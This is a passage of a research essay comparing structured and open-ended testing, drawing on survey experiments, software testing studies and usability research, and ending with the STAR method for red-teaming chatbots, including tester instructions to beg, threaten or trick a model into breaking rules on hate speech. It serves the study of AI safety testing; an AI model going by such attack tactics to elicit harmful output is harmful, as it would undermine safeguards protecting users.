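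The comment made a difference for only one of the four bugs Spadini and colleagues studied. When it was about a missing check for empty ("null") values, which reviewers do not usually look for, readers became much more likely to find a second bug of that kind. A comment about a type of bug reviewers normally look for made no difference, presumably because they were already looking for it. The researchers found no sign that either comment made people miss other bugs. With a sample of 85, they could have missed a small effect of this kind, but they would probably have detected one on the scale of the missed breast mass.

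### What a named target costs, and how far this applies to chatbots

The experiments are easier to reconcile if we distinguish information about a possible problem from a task to complete. People given the earlier reviewer's comment or the remark about liver donors learned where a problem might be without getting extra work, and they didn't notice detectably less of everything else. Marking every nodule, counting instrument movements and testing three hypotheses all took effort, and people who did them noticed less of everything else. This reading is tentative because it compares small experiments that also differed in many other ways. If it is right, telling testers "this model sometimes leaks addresses" should make them miss fewer other problems than asking them to try 50 times to make it leak one.

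Naming a failure in the instructions should help most when testers could recognise it but would not think to look for it. It should help little when they are already looking for it or lack the knowledge to recognise it. Naming familiar harms, such as profanity, may therefore add few findings, while naming an unfamiliar category could add many.

Among these tasks, code review is the closest to reading a chatbot's replies, because both involve text that reviewers can reread at their own pace. There is little other evidence about written material. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) noted in *Don't blink* that nobody had yet studied inattentional blindness in people reading written radiology reports. They inserted either a misplaced medical finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who* into such a report and asked physicians to interpret it. They mainly compared these two insertions,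 and that comparison does not show how different instructions would have changed what the physicians noticed.

Chatbot testers know they are looking for failures, so they should notice surprises more readily than the radiologists noticed the gorilla. But they also have to plan their next message while reading the last reply, and the surgeons' results suggest that this kind of load makes people notice less. The researchers in these experiments also knew exactly what they had planted, whereas two careful testers may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer contains a failure.

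The largest difference is that the radiologists and code reviewers inspected finished material, while a chatbot tester first has to write the messages that make the system fail. The instructions therefore also influence which replies the system produces. Yanai and Lercher's students come closest to this, since they saw the gorilla only if they chose to draw the plot. If a tester overlooks a wrong dose, someone else could still find it later in the saved conversation, but there will be no such conversation if the instructions steered every tester away from medicine.

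## What do survey experiments show about lists and open questions?

A closed question gives people a list of answers to choose from, and an open question lets them answer in their own words. Survey researchers compare the two in split-sample experiments, in which they randomly divide respondents into groups and ask each group a different version of the question. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the wording. Guided and open-ended testing instructions differ in a similar way, but testers have to find failures, whereas survey respondents only have to give an opinion.

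### Answers that do not fit the list

In 1979 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published an experiment on what Americans would most prefer in a job. Some people saw a card with five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Others saw no card and answered in their own words. Salganik reports in *Wiki surveys* that nearly 60% of these open answers fell outside the five categories. A researcher who had used only the card would have had no sign that any answers were missing.

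Pew Research Center's *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* (2008) describes a similar experiment, run just after that year's US presidential election. Interviewers asked 744 voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. They read a list of five issues, in random order, to another 756 voters and asked which of those had mattered most.

| Issue | In their own words | From the list |
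|---|---|---|
| The economy | 35% | 58% |
| The war in Iraq | 5% | 10% |
| Health care | 4% | 8% |
| Terrorism | 6% | 8% |
| Energy policy | Under 0.5% | 6% |
| Anything else | 43% | 8% |
| Don't know | 7% | 2% |

The economy was the most common answer whether or not people heard the list of five issues, so the list did not change the top answer. But the listed issues made up 90% of answers from people who heard the list and only about 50% from people who answered in their own words. The unlisted answers from the second group included the candidates themselves (9%), moral and social issues such as abortion (7%), and taxes or the distribution of income (7%). Each of these was more common in that group than Iraq, health care or terrorism.

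The national exit poll offered the same five issues as Pew's list and got nearly the same percentages, with 63% choosing the economy. Both polls left out the same answers, so someone comparing them might have mistaken the match for confirmation.

The list also hid more of what John McCain's voters thought than of what Barack Obama's voters thought. Among McCain's voters, 46% chose the economy from the list, but only 18% named it or something related unprompted. The figures for Obama's voters were 68% and 50%. A list of harm categories could likewise hide more of some testers' concerns than of others', for example if it covers the failures that engineers worry about but few of those that teachers would raise.

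The breadth of a category also affects how many people choose it. In the 2004 US election exit poll, "moral values" ranked among the top issues. Mystery Pollster (2004), a blog about polling, describes how Pew then gave half of a sample the exit poll's list and let the other half answer freely. Of those who answered freely, 27% named Iraq and 9% named moral values. Another 5% mentioned honesty or integrity, 3% abortion, and 2% a candidate's religion or morals, and all of these people could have chosen "moral values" from a list. A broad heading such as "harmful advice" might also collect many findings that have little in common, and its total would then be of little use in deciding which failure to fix.

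Putting an issue on a list does not always raise its rank. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* reports that 18% of voters polled before the 2012 election volunteered foreign policy as most important, which put it third. It came seventh of nine when voters rated the importance of each issue. The two questions asked for different things, so the ranks are not strictly comparable. Still, a list reminds people of every item on it, so an issue they would have thought of anyway can fall in rank.

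### Does inviting other answers undo the effect?

Pew's interviewers did not tell people they could go outside the list, and recorded "other" only when someone volunteered it. Anthropic's instructions to its crowdworkers did include an explicit invitation: "make up your own".

Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported a hard test of such an invitation in a 1987 article in *Science*. They chose four problems that Americans rarely volunteer when asked for the most important problem facing the country. They read these four to one group, adding that people could name a different problem if they preferred, and gave the other group no list.

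| Most important problem | In their own words (171 people) | From the list, other answers invited (178 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of public schools | 1.2% | 32.0% |
| Pollution | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Legalised abortion | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Energy shortage | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Any other problem | 93.0% | 39.3% |
| Don't know | 4.7% | 0.6% |

The four problems made up about 2% of answers without the list and 60% with it. Only 70 of the 178 people who heard the list named a problem outside it, even though they were invited to, compared with 159 of the 171 who did not hear it. The list therefore changed the answers of more than half of the people who would otherwise have named something else. The list was deliberately poor, so people should have found it easy to give a different answer.

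Some of them may have had good reason to change their answer. A parent who would have said "inflation" might hear schools mentioned and decide that schools matter more. Others probably took the list as a hint about the sort of problem the interviewer had in mind, or settled for an acceptable answer to save effort. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations, and the fault-tree experiment had the same problem.

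The invitation may still have helped. With Schuman and Scott's list, off-list answers were about 42% as common as they were without the list. In Pew's 2008 survey, which offered no invitation, they were only about 19% as common. But the two lists differed so much that the invitation may not explain the gap. Testing this would require an experiment that used the same list with and without the invitation.

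Salganik describes the wiki survey, a format that gives people's additions more weight. Respondents repeatedly choose between two ideas and can add their own at any point, and their additions join the pool that later respondents see. New York City's Mayor's Office started one in 2010 with 25 ideas for a greener city. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and contributed 464 new ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants.

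One would expect most of the top ten to come from participants, because their ideas would have made up about 90% of the pool even if the office had approved only half of them. The result still shows that the original list lacked many ideas that people liked at least as much as its best ones. The survey added approved ideas to the pool, whereas in most test exercises a tester's unexpected finding goes into a report and the other testers continue with the list they had.

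### Checklists of side effects

Medical researchers have a strong argument for lists, because patients in drug trials often don't mention symptoms unless someone asks about them. An *adverse event* is any unwanted medical occurrence during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. In 2006 Bent, Padula and Avins reported a study that randomly assigned 214 men with enlarged prostates to one of three ways of asking about such events. One group answered an open question, another answered an open question that included a definition of an adverse event, and the third completed a checklist of 53 common side effects.

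Men given the checklist reported 238 adverse events, while men asked the two open questions reported 11 and 14. In the checklist group, 77% of men reported at least one event, compared with 13% and 14% in the open-question groups. Explaining what counted as an adverse event made almost no difference, but in the code-review experiment, an instruction that named security and defined a vulnerability helped a great deal. The most likely reason is that "security" pointed reviewers to a particular kind of problem, while patients given a definition of adverse events still had to search their memory of a whole month.

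The men had all spent that month taking a placebo, so none of the 238 events was a side effect of an active drug. Most of the symptoms were probably real, since men of that age have headaches, bad nights and upset stomachs in any given month. A checklist gives them a reason to mention these. A trial can account for such background symptoms by giving the same checklist to people on the drug and people on the placebo, then comparing the two rates. A red team usually has no such comparison group, although testing an older model with the same instructions could serve a similar purpose.

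Specific questions can also prompt mostly valid reports. In *Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events*, physicians reviewed 1,011 reports of possible harm from a survey of former hospital patients. They judged that 88% of the 613 reports prompted by questions about four areas of care were adverse events, as were 87% of the 344 prompted by questions about 11 symptoms and conditions. A single broader question, about whether complications had forced the patient back to hospital, added 54 reports, of which physicians accepted only five. They attributed most of the rest to the underlying illness or found too little evidence. The broader question may have been at a disadvantage because patients had already reported the clearest cases, and nobody assigned the questions at random.

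A later systematic review covered 33 studies that compared ways of asking trial participants about adverse effects. More specific questions consistently produced more reports. Where the reviewers could calculate a ratio, the share of participants who reported at least one event was 12% to 64% as large with an open question as with a checklist. The studies disagreed about whether open questions miss important effects. Six suggested that people mentioned their more severe or bothersome symptoms when first asked an open question, and that the checklist then added milder ones. In two others, some quite severe effects came to light only in an interview, and still others found no difference in the kinds of effects reported. The reviewers concluded that the methods may complement each other, and noted that a very long list takes participants too long to answer.

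Open questions have an advantage when an existing list is out of date. UIC Today's *Open-ended questions improve accuracy of patient medication lists* reports research on electronic medical records, which may not show what drugs a patient is taking. Doctors could get a more accurate list by starting with open-ended questions. Checking the existing entries one by one would help find drugs the patient has stopped taking, but it would be a poor way to find drugs that nobody recorded.

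### Do open answers show what matters to people?

Defenders of open questions say that the answers reveal what respondents care about. Critics reply that the answers may instead depend on how articulate respondents are or on what happens to come to mind. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, examined the concern about articulacy using questions from American political surveys. Almost everyone answered the open questions, and the few who did not seemed uninterested in the particular topic rather than unable to answer open questions in general.

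This is reassuring about who answers open questions, but less so about how much they write. Pew Research Center notes that people still skip open questions more often than closed ones. A red-team report also takes far more writing than naming a political issue. Testers who write easily may describe an odd failure that others notice but leave out because it is hard to explain.

Geer (1991) then tested experimentally, in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, whether open answers reflect people's important concerns. He concluded that on balance they do, and suggested that pollsters ask more open questions. Even if that is right, people may not mention an important concern when the question does not seem to be about it. In another experiment in their 1987 article, Schuman and Scott asked about the most important national or world events or changes of the previous half-century.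 Only about 1% of people volunteered the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it from a list. People almost certainly knew about computers, but many probably took the question to be about wars and politics, so in this case the list corrected an omission.

The wording of an open question also affects people's answers. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) randomly assigned 906 people to one of four open questions, none of which mentioned any issue.

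| What the question asked for | Named the economy or unemployment | Named global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| The most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| The most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| The most serious future problem for the world if nobody stops it | 10% | 25% |

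The researchers repeated the comparison between the first and last wordings by telephone with 1,005 people. Mentions of the environment rose from 2% to 21%, and mentions of the economy fell from 54% to 16%. In a third experiment, replacing "important" with "serious" in the traditional question made little difference, so the change came mainly from other parts of the wording. In the telephone survey, 76% of people wanted the government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into serious future problems. The traditional question therefore missed something many people cared about, because it asked only about their own country and the present.

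The wording of an open-ended testing instruction also steers testers, even when it names no harm category. "Find the worst answer this chatbot gives" would probably lead them to look for shocking single replies. "Find the worst thing that could happen to someone who uses this chatbot every day for a year" would lead them to look for dependence, bad habits and slowly accumulating errors. The survey experiments give solid support to Felin and colleagues' argument that open-ended exploration is never neutral, without relying on the hidden gorilla study.

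### Applying the results to testing instructions

These experiments give good reason to expect that listing harm categories will increase reports of the listed failures and reduce reports of others, even when the instructions invite testers to look beyond the list. The size of the reduction is harder to predict. Most survey respondents had to give one answer, so choosing schools meant not choosing inflation, but a tester has many conversations and can try both listed and unlisted harms until time runs out. The men who used the checklist in the prostate trial could also tick as many symptoms as they liked. Reports of unlisted failures should therefore fall most when time is short or when each tester has to pick a single topic.

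Lists may also make uncomfortable subjects easier to raise. *Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons for Their Behavior* (2014) argues that reading out possible answers signals that embarrassing ones are acceptable and spares people from putting them into words. A tester who feels awkward about typing sexual messages to a chatbot at work may be more willing if "sexual content" is on the list. If it isn't listed, a low count of sexual-content failures could reflect the testers' embarrassment.

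Changing a question's wording tends to affect percentages more than comparisons between groups. Schuman and Presser ran more than 200 experiments in almost three dozen national surveys. Presser (2022) recalls in *The Role of Doubt in Conceiving Research* that changing a question's form often shifted the percentages, sometimes by a lot, but usually left the relationships between variables unchanged. By analogy, the finding that one model fails more often than another under the same instructions may be more trustworthy than either model's failure count.

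Presser also gives an exception, which concerns attendance at religious services. In the early 1990s, surveys that asked Americans directly about their attendance put the weekly rate at around 40%, a figure that had hardly changed for decades. Time diaries, in which people listed everything they had done the day before, put it at 29% and showed a substantial fall since 1965. People apparently overstated their attendance when asked directly, and this hid the decline. Similarly, a developer that tests every new model with the same instructions could see steady results while something the instructions don't cover changes.

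Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, warns against both taking survey percentages literally and dismissing them as the product of clever wording. In their 1981 book, as quoted by the publisher Rosenfeld Media, Schuman and Presser wrote that their results did not strongly support the superiority of open questions, but that eliminating them would be "a serious mistake". Schuman (2008), in *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys*, recommends combining open and closed questions to build closed questions that are manageable and likely to be valid.

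When the same people test for listed harms and do open-ended testing, the order matters. Yeager and colleagues asked everyone in their telephone survey two versions of the question, but analysed only each person's first answer because one version could affect the answer to the next. Working through a list of harms could similarly affect what testers look for when they explore afterwards. Starting with the open-ended work, or giving it to people who have not seen the list, would avoid this problem.

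## Do software testers find more defects with scripts or by exploring?

Unlike survey researchers, researchers who study software testers can plant defects in a program beforehand, so they know at least some of the defects there are to find. Three such experiments have compared exploratory testing with test-case-based testing, all on the same text editor.

### One feature, two methods

A written test case for a text editor's find-and-replace box might have these steps: open the sample file, type "cat" in the first field and "dog" in the second, press Replace All, and check that every "cat" has become "dog". The tester follows the steps and records a pass or a failure.

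An exploratory tester might get only a charter, a short statement of the goal, such as "Test find and replace as a typical user would." They might begin with the same replacement, notice that "category" has become "dogegory", and look for a whole-words option. They might then press Undo and find that it reverses only the last replacement. They choose each test based on the previous result. The scripted tester may see "dogegory" too, but the expected result in the test case is that every "cat" becomes "dog", so they could reasonably record a pass. They won't press Undo unless a test case includes that step.

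This invented explorer was lucky. Another might never try an empty search field or a replacement text of 10,000 characters, both of which a careful author of test cases would have included.

### Two experiments with students

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007), in *Defect Detection Efficiency*, compared scripted and exploratory testing with 79 advanced software engineering students in Helsinki. The students tested jEdit, an open-source text editor that already had defects. The researchers added 25 more to one set of features and 24 to another. Each student spent one 90-minute session exploring one set and another 90-minute session running test cases on the other. The students had written the test cases beforehand, which took them seven hours on average.

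Students found an average of 7.0 defects by exploring and 6.4 with test cases. If the methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in eleven, so the researchers did not count it as a real difference. The difference in false reports was clearer. Students filed an average of 2.1 with test cases and 1.0 when exploring. A report counted as false if nobody could understand it, if it repeated an earlier report or if it described a defect that did not exist.

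Many students complained that they had run out of time, so Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the experiment without a time limit (*Are Test Cases Needed?*, 2013), using 51 students from a later year and a smaller set of features. The students found slightly more defects with test cases, an average of 6.1 against 5.5 when exploring, but again the gap could easily be due to chance. They also filed more false reports with test cases, 2.9 against 1.8.

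These results do not prove that the methods are equally good. Itkonen and Mäntylä calculate that their comparison had a statistical power of only 0.39, so it would probably have missed a difference as small as the one they observed. But one method did slightly better in the first experiment and the other did slightly better in the second, which makes a consistent advantage for either less likely.

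The result on false reports is more solid because it appeared both times. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people following a test case report each mismatch with the expected result without working out what caused it, so one fault can produce several reports. The students were following cases they had written themselves, so misreading someone else's instructions can't explain the result.

### A third experiment with a much larger gap

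*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) used jEdit again, with 46 students and 24 professionals from three companies. The experiment had four runs, one at a university and three in industry. Each person used only one method. The 35 who explored found an average of 8.3 defects each, and the 35 who used test cases found an average of 1.8.

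| | 2007 experiment | Replication | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 professionals |
| Methods per person | Both | Both | One |
| Time spent exploring | 1.5 hours | 4.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Time spent running test cases | 1.5 hours | 5.4 hours | 1.5 hours, including writing them |
| Time spent writing test cases beforehand | 7 hours | 14.1 hours | None |
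| Defects per person, exploring | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Defects per person, test cases | 6.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| False reports per person, exploring | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| False reports per person, test cases | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Preparation time probably explains most of the difference between the experiments. The students in the replication spent about 2.6 hours writing cases for every hour running them. If the test-case group in the third experiment divided its 90 minutes in the same proportion, it had about 25 minutes left for testing. An explorer who found 8.3 defects in 90 minutes at a steady pace would have found about 2.3 in 25 minutes, which is not far from the test-case group's 1.8. This rough calculation suggests that the explorers did better mainly because they spent more of the session testing.

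Whether to count the time spent writing test cases depends on whether they are reused. For a single test it clearly counts, and in the replication exploring found 1.49 defects per hour of work, compared with 0.33 for test cases. If a company runs the same cases on ten successive versions, each run accounts for only a tenth of the writing time. With the replication's figures, a run would take about 6.8 hours, including that tenth, compared with 4.6 hours for exploring. The gap shrinks from more than fourfold to about one and a half times, although later runs of an old case mostly show whether something that used to work still does.

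The difference in false reports between the two groups was not statistically significant in the third experiment. The paper gives totals of 27 for explorers and 44 for the test-case group, but its separate figures for students and professionals add up to 44 for each group. With either set of totals, about 40% of the test-case group's reports were false, compared with no more than 13% of the explorers' reports, because the test-case group found so few real defects.

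Time may also affect the two methods differently. In the replication, students who spent longer running test cases tended to find more defects (a correlation of 0.45), but those who spent longer exploring did not (0.03). Itkonen and Mäntylä propose that a lack of time hurts testing with test cases more than exploration. Explorers may also run out of ideas, while testers with a list still have items to work through. However, the researchers did not set how long each student worked, and weaker explorers may have needed longer.

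### Did the methods find different kinds of defect?

The number of distinct defects a whole group finds with each method is a better measure of blind spots than the number each tester finds, because two testers could find six defects each and have none in common. *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing* (Itkonen, 2011) reports that the students in the 2007 experiment together found 85 distinct defects by exploring and 82 with test cases. In the replication, students found 46 defects in all, of which 38 turned up under both methods, two only through exploring and six only through test cases. Individually, though, the students missed most of the defects in the features they tested, whichever method they used.

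The researchers also classified the reported defects. The next table combines some of their categories and counts a defect once for each person who found it.

| Share of defect reports | 2007 exploring | 2007 test cases | Replication exploring | Replication test cases | Third exploring | Third test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or critical | 37% | 42% | 40% | 39% | 45% | 26% |
| Interface or usability problem | 16% | 11% | 18% | 19% | 12% | 31% |
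| Needs two or more actions or inputs to appear | 20% | 18% | 46% | 51% | 35% | 21% |

Neither method was consistently better at finding a particular type of defect. In 2007, explorers reported a higher proportion of interface and usability problems than testers with test cases, and a slightly lower proportion of serious defects. In the third experiment, their proportion of interface and usability problems was far lower and their proportion of serious defects much higher. This unusual mix may be another effect of the 90-minute limit. Someone who has to write and run test cases in that time will probably start with the basic functions, and Afzal and colleagues suggest that their test-case group lacked the time to concentrate on critical functions.

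In the 2007 experiment, students found planted defects about equally often with both methods, but they found more of jEdit's own defects by exploring. This may be because researchers who plant defects think of similar ones to people who write test cases. If so, experiments with planted defects could underestimate what exploration adds. This is speculative, since the overall difference in 2007 was small enough to be due to chance.

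### Bolton's objections to the 2007 study

Michael Bolton, a testing consultant who favours exploratory approaches, criticises the first experiment at length in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*. He writes that he would have liked to cite the study as a win for exploration, but it has too many problems.

His main complaint is that the paper compares the methods' efficiency without counting the seven hours of preparation, which it first mentions on its eighth page. The later experiments support his view that this matters. He also asks what the explorers could have found with seven more hours. Judging by the replication, they might not have found much more, since time spent exploring was unrelated to the number of defects found. But those students were testing a small set of features, and a large product would give explorers more to do.

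Bolton also objects that most of the students were novices. Of the 79, 63 had never tested software. He compares this to studying novice jugglers, who would drop about as many objects whether they were juggling balls or knives. The third experiment partly addresses this objection because it tested professionals, who had about four years of testing experience on average. They found 10.0 defects each by exploring and 2.6 with test cases. However, the experiment had the same time problem, and only 12 professionals used each method.

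He is less persuasive on training. He found no mention in the paper of students being taught exploratory methods, but Itkonen and Mäntylä later described a 90-minute lecture and reported that the training was the same in both experiments. A lecture is still little preparation for a skill that people learn by practising. The students also had only one session, while skilled explorers return to the same area several times and use what they learned before.

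The paper never describes which bugs each method found or missed, and this is the objection most relevant to blind spots. Tables of severity and type only partly fill that gap, because two defects can both be classed as "severe" and "wrong function" even when one is obvious to anyone writing test cases and the other would surprise everyone.

### Whose instructions were they?

In the DevelopSense critique, Bolton calls testing strongly scripted when the tester acts on another person's ideas or on ideas formed earlier. The testers in all three experiments wrote their own test cases, so the experiments covered only the second kind of scripting.

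This severely limits how far the experiments apply to red teaming, where a developer usually writes the instructions and other people follow them. Someone else's script can leave out tests that the tester would have thought of. A tester's own script leaves out much less, because it draws on the same person's knowledge. The experiments therefore compared planning ahead with deciding on the spot. The similar results in the first two are evidence that planning does little harm to the range of defects people find, but not that following someone else's plan is harmless.

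The explorers also worked under instructions. Their charter listed the features to test, the test techniques to use and what to check for each function: whether it matched the user manual, did anything it should not, behaved as a typical user would expect and worked properly with other functions. In the replication, the charter also excluded hardware faults such as a broken hard drive. On the five-level scale of exploration, this is closer to medium than to freestyle. Both methods covered the same features, so students using either had little reason to test other features.

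Itkonen and Mäntylä are not surprised that the two methods revealed similar defects, because the testers had the same knowledge, documentation and training in both conditions. A newcomer following a specialist's script might well find more defects than they would alone. A short security instruction had a similar effect in the code-review experiment. But a specialist who had to follow a newcomer's script might not get to use their own knowledge.

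### What experienced testers notice along the way

Itkonen's thesis also reports a field study of eight testers in 12 exploratory sessions at software companies. He and his colleagues watched the sessions and analysed how the testers recognised each failure. The testers found about 20% of the failures while testing something else.

The testers had no list of expected results, so they recognised failures from their knowledge of the subject and its users, of the system, and of software in general. Recognising presentation faults and bad error messages mostly took only general knowledge of software, while recognising incorrect results depended strongly on knowledge of the subject. The same division probably applies to chatbots, since anyone can see that a reply has broken off in the middle, but spotting a wrong drug dose takes medical knowledge.

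The failures that testers recognised through subject knowledge were easy to trigger. About 80% of them were visible immediately or after one action or input, compared with just over half of all the failures. The hard part in such cases is knowing that the result is wrong, so a specialist with little testing experience could be useful.

All the sessions were exploratory, so the study doesn't show how many side effects the same people would have noticed with a script. A script gives testers an expected result to check and a next step to take, and the experiments with radiologists and surgeons suggest that such tasks can make people notice less of everything else. A tester who does spot something odd also needs permission to follow it up. In interviews at three companies, Itkonen found that people explored partly because it let them do this. For example, when they checked whether a developer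 had fixed a defect, they also looked for new ones nearby.

In another study in the thesis, also of three companies, dedicated testers filed about 10% of 4,923 defect reports. Managers, developers and customers each filed more. Many of them probably came across the defects while doing their own work, without any testing instructions.

### Between free exploration and a full script

To see what testers thought of the five levels of exploration, Ghazi and colleagues held discussions with 20 practitioners at four companies in Sweden, including Ericsson and Sony Mobile. One group wrote instructions at different levels for testing a feature that lets a phone use a memory card as internal storage. The high-exploration instructions gave only the goal of verifying the feature. The medium-exploration instructions added specific goals, such as trying cards of different speeds and moving a card to another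 device. The low-exploration instructions listed the steps: insert the card, set it up as internal storage, copy files to it from a computer, read them on the phone, and save.

The low-exploration version also explained that the test was meant to ensure no data was lost. Someone following its five steps would find a loss that happens during copying, but not one that happens when the card moves to another phone, which the medium version explicitly covers. So the more detailed instructions gave a precise route through one part of the feature but left out some of what the looser ones covered.

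The practitioners thought freestyle and high exploration were best for finding important and unknown defects. One said, "every time we get new people in the team, we find new defects". Others warned that newcomers without the relevant knowledge could get lost without a script. The group rated medium exploration as good for keeping track of what had been tested, but preferred low exploration or full scripts for checking legal requirements.

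These are opinions, and the participants had not used all five levels in their work. The companies had also chosen participants partly for their interest in exploratory testing. Still, the ratings suggest that a little structure could solve the record-keeping problem while leaving testers most of their freedom. In *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing*, Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017) propose a way for teams to divide their time among the levels rather than settle on one.

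*Automated Soap Opera Testing Directed by LLMs and Scenario Knowledge* (2024) gives a more concrete example of testing at an intermediate level. In a soap opera test, the tester acts out an eventful, exaggerated story about someone using a program. Six people using this method reported 57 bugs in the browser Firefox, the website builder WordPress and the podcast app AntennaPod. All six said it let them detect unexpected bugs partway through a story, beyond the expected results they had been given. When one story called for adding a search engine to Firefox, the tester tried adding a duplicate of an existing one. The study had no scripted group for comparison, so the 57 bugs show only that a set storyline leaves room for discoveries.

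A proper test would vary the amount of guidance given towards the same known defect. *GUITestScape* (2026) does this for AI agents that test Android apps. It has 508 known defects in 61 apps, and its 384 tasks lead to the affected functions from different starting points and with different amounts of guidance, without revealing the defect or the expected behaviour. The same design would work for people, with one group writing the tasks and another carrying them out.

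### Usability tests, where someone else sets the tasks

In usability testing, a researcher watches people use a product and notes where they get stuck. The researcher usually gives participants their tasks, such as "book a double room for two nights in March". Usability tests are therefore a better guide to the effects of someone else's instructions than the jEdit experiments are, although participants are using the product rather than looking for faults.

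Lindgaard and Chattratichart (2007), in *Usability testing*, compared results from nine professional teams that had independently tested the same hotel website. Teams that set more tasks found a significantly larger share of the problems, but teams with more participants did not. This makes sense if participants run into problems mainly on the pages their tasks take them to. A tenth person booking the same room will mostly meet the obstacles the first nine met, while a new task, such as cancelling the booking, takes participants to other pages.

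Nine teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the number of participants. Teams that wrote more tasks may also have been more thorough in other ways. The number of participants clearly matters when it is very small. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) ran a usability test with 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five had found 99% of the known problems, and others only 55%. The worst group of ten had found 80%, and the worst group of 20 had found 95%.

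The two findings are compatible because the percentages in the second study are shares of the problems that its own participants revealed. A problem in a part of the product that nobody visited would not count as missed, however many people took part. Adding participants makes a test more reliable within the area its tasks cover, and that area can be extended with more tasks.

Different teams also find very different problems. Creative Bloq's *Usability testing myths* describes a series of studies in which many professional teams evaluated the same product. Even with 15 or more teams, about 60% of the problems were reported by only one team. This is probably partly because the teams chose different tasks, but they also recruited different people and may have disagreed about what counted as a problem.

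A list of tasks can be biased even when it is long. Richard Cordes argues in *Task-Selection Bias* (2001) that evaluators tend to choose tasks that the product supports, so the test is unlikely to reveal that people want a missing function. Participants may also assume that a task must be possible because they were given it, and so keep trying for longer than they would at home. Cordes proposes letting users define some of the tasks.

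Center Centre's *Interview-Based Tasks* describes a method in which the researcher interviews each participant about their interests, then agrees on tasks with them during the session. This brings in needs the researcher had not thought of, but it makes participants harder to compare, since each does different tasks and some may choose easier ones than others.

Red teamers are less likely to assume that every task is possible, because they expect the system to resist them. But the selection problem still applies. A developer who writes test tasks from a list of the product's intended uses will tend to miss what happens when people use it for something else, such as asking a shopping assistant about chest pain.

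### What scripts do better

The strongest practical argument for scripts is that other people can repeat them. A tester who finds a crash after half an hour of exploring may not remember the steps that led to it. Ghazi and colleagues heard that developers want very detailed steps for reproducing a defect, but that testers who concentrate on recording the steps stop exploring. Students in the replication also complained that keeping a log interrupted their work. At one company in Itkonen's interviews, a single task in the product could take a hundred steps or more, which made defects hard to reproduce.

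Repeating tests also matters after a fix, because developers often break one feature while repairing another. They therefore rerun old tests on each new version, a practice called regression testing. If a case that passed last month fails today, the cause is almost certainly in the software, because the test has not changed. Some advocates of exploration reply that varying the tests would catch more new defects, but Afzal and colleagues note that this claim still lacks evidence. Even if it is correct, varied tests make it harder to tell whether one version is better than another.

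Scripts help managers divide work among many people, see what remains and avoid repeating tests. They also give auditors, customers and regulators something to inspect. When a standard requires specific behaviour, a written case with an expected result is the obvious way to show that someone checked it. Itkonen and Mäntylä accept that these benefits could justify test cases even if the cases don't help people find more defects, especially in large organisations and for products that need formal certification.

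The record can create too much confidence, though. One Swedish practitioner said exploring gives much less sense of coverage than ticking off 100 test cases. The students in both Helsinki experiments also believed they had covered the features better with test cases, although as a group they found almost the same number of distinct defects either way. Ticked-off test cases show that someone ran the planned tests, but how much of the product those tests covered depends on who wrote them and what the writers thought to test.

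## Does guided or open-ended testing of AI models cover more ground?

The jEdit experiments compared two methods on the same program. The main early comparison for AI models is looser, because it compares conversations from one exercise with those from two others, which different people ran on different models. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, made this comparison at Google to support a method of guided testing. They concluded that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than highly structured ones. Their figures show that detailed instructions direct testers to the areas the organisers choose, but the figures are much weaker evidence about open-ended testing, partly because neither of the other exercises was fully open-ended.

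### How STAR builds its instructions

STAR stands for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming". For each conversation, a program assembles a new set of instructions from up to five parts.

| Part | Who chooses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to break | The program | Do not give access to goods or services that cause direct physical harm |
| Level of adversariality | The program | High: beg, threaten, persuade or trick the chatbot |
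| Use case | The program | Looking for facts or explanations |
| Topic | The red teamer | Anything on which the chatbot might break the rule |
| Demographic group to target | The program | Black women (only for rules on hate speech and stereotypes) |

This setup is roughly medium on the five-level scale of exploration. The instructions fix the target and the tone, but the red teamer picks the topic, writes every message and decides when to stop. Red teamers who can't think of a topic can ask for random suggestions from a public list.

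In January 2024, red teamers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed proprietary model, averaging about 16 turns each. The paper gives the number of red teamers as 227 in one place and 286 in another. It focuses on hate speech and stereotypes. For these, the program drew at random from 15 groups, made up of four racial labels, three gender labels and eight combinations of the two.

Drawing the parts at random lets each conversation count towards several results. A gentle attack on Black women counts towards the results for Black people, women, Black women and gentle attacks, so studying one part at a time takes no extra conversations. Studying combinations takes more conversations because 15 groups at three levels of adversariality make 45 combinations for each rule, and 50 conversations on each combination would come to 2,250 per rule.

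The attacks were spread almost evenly over the groups, except for a few for which the team could not recruit enough people. This helped the team find a failure that is hard to see in single replies. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant differences by race or gender alone in how often the model produced hateful or stereotyped content. When they looked at race and gender together, the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. They describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating, but an open-ended exercise would rarely produce enough comparable conversations about each group to attempt such an analysis.

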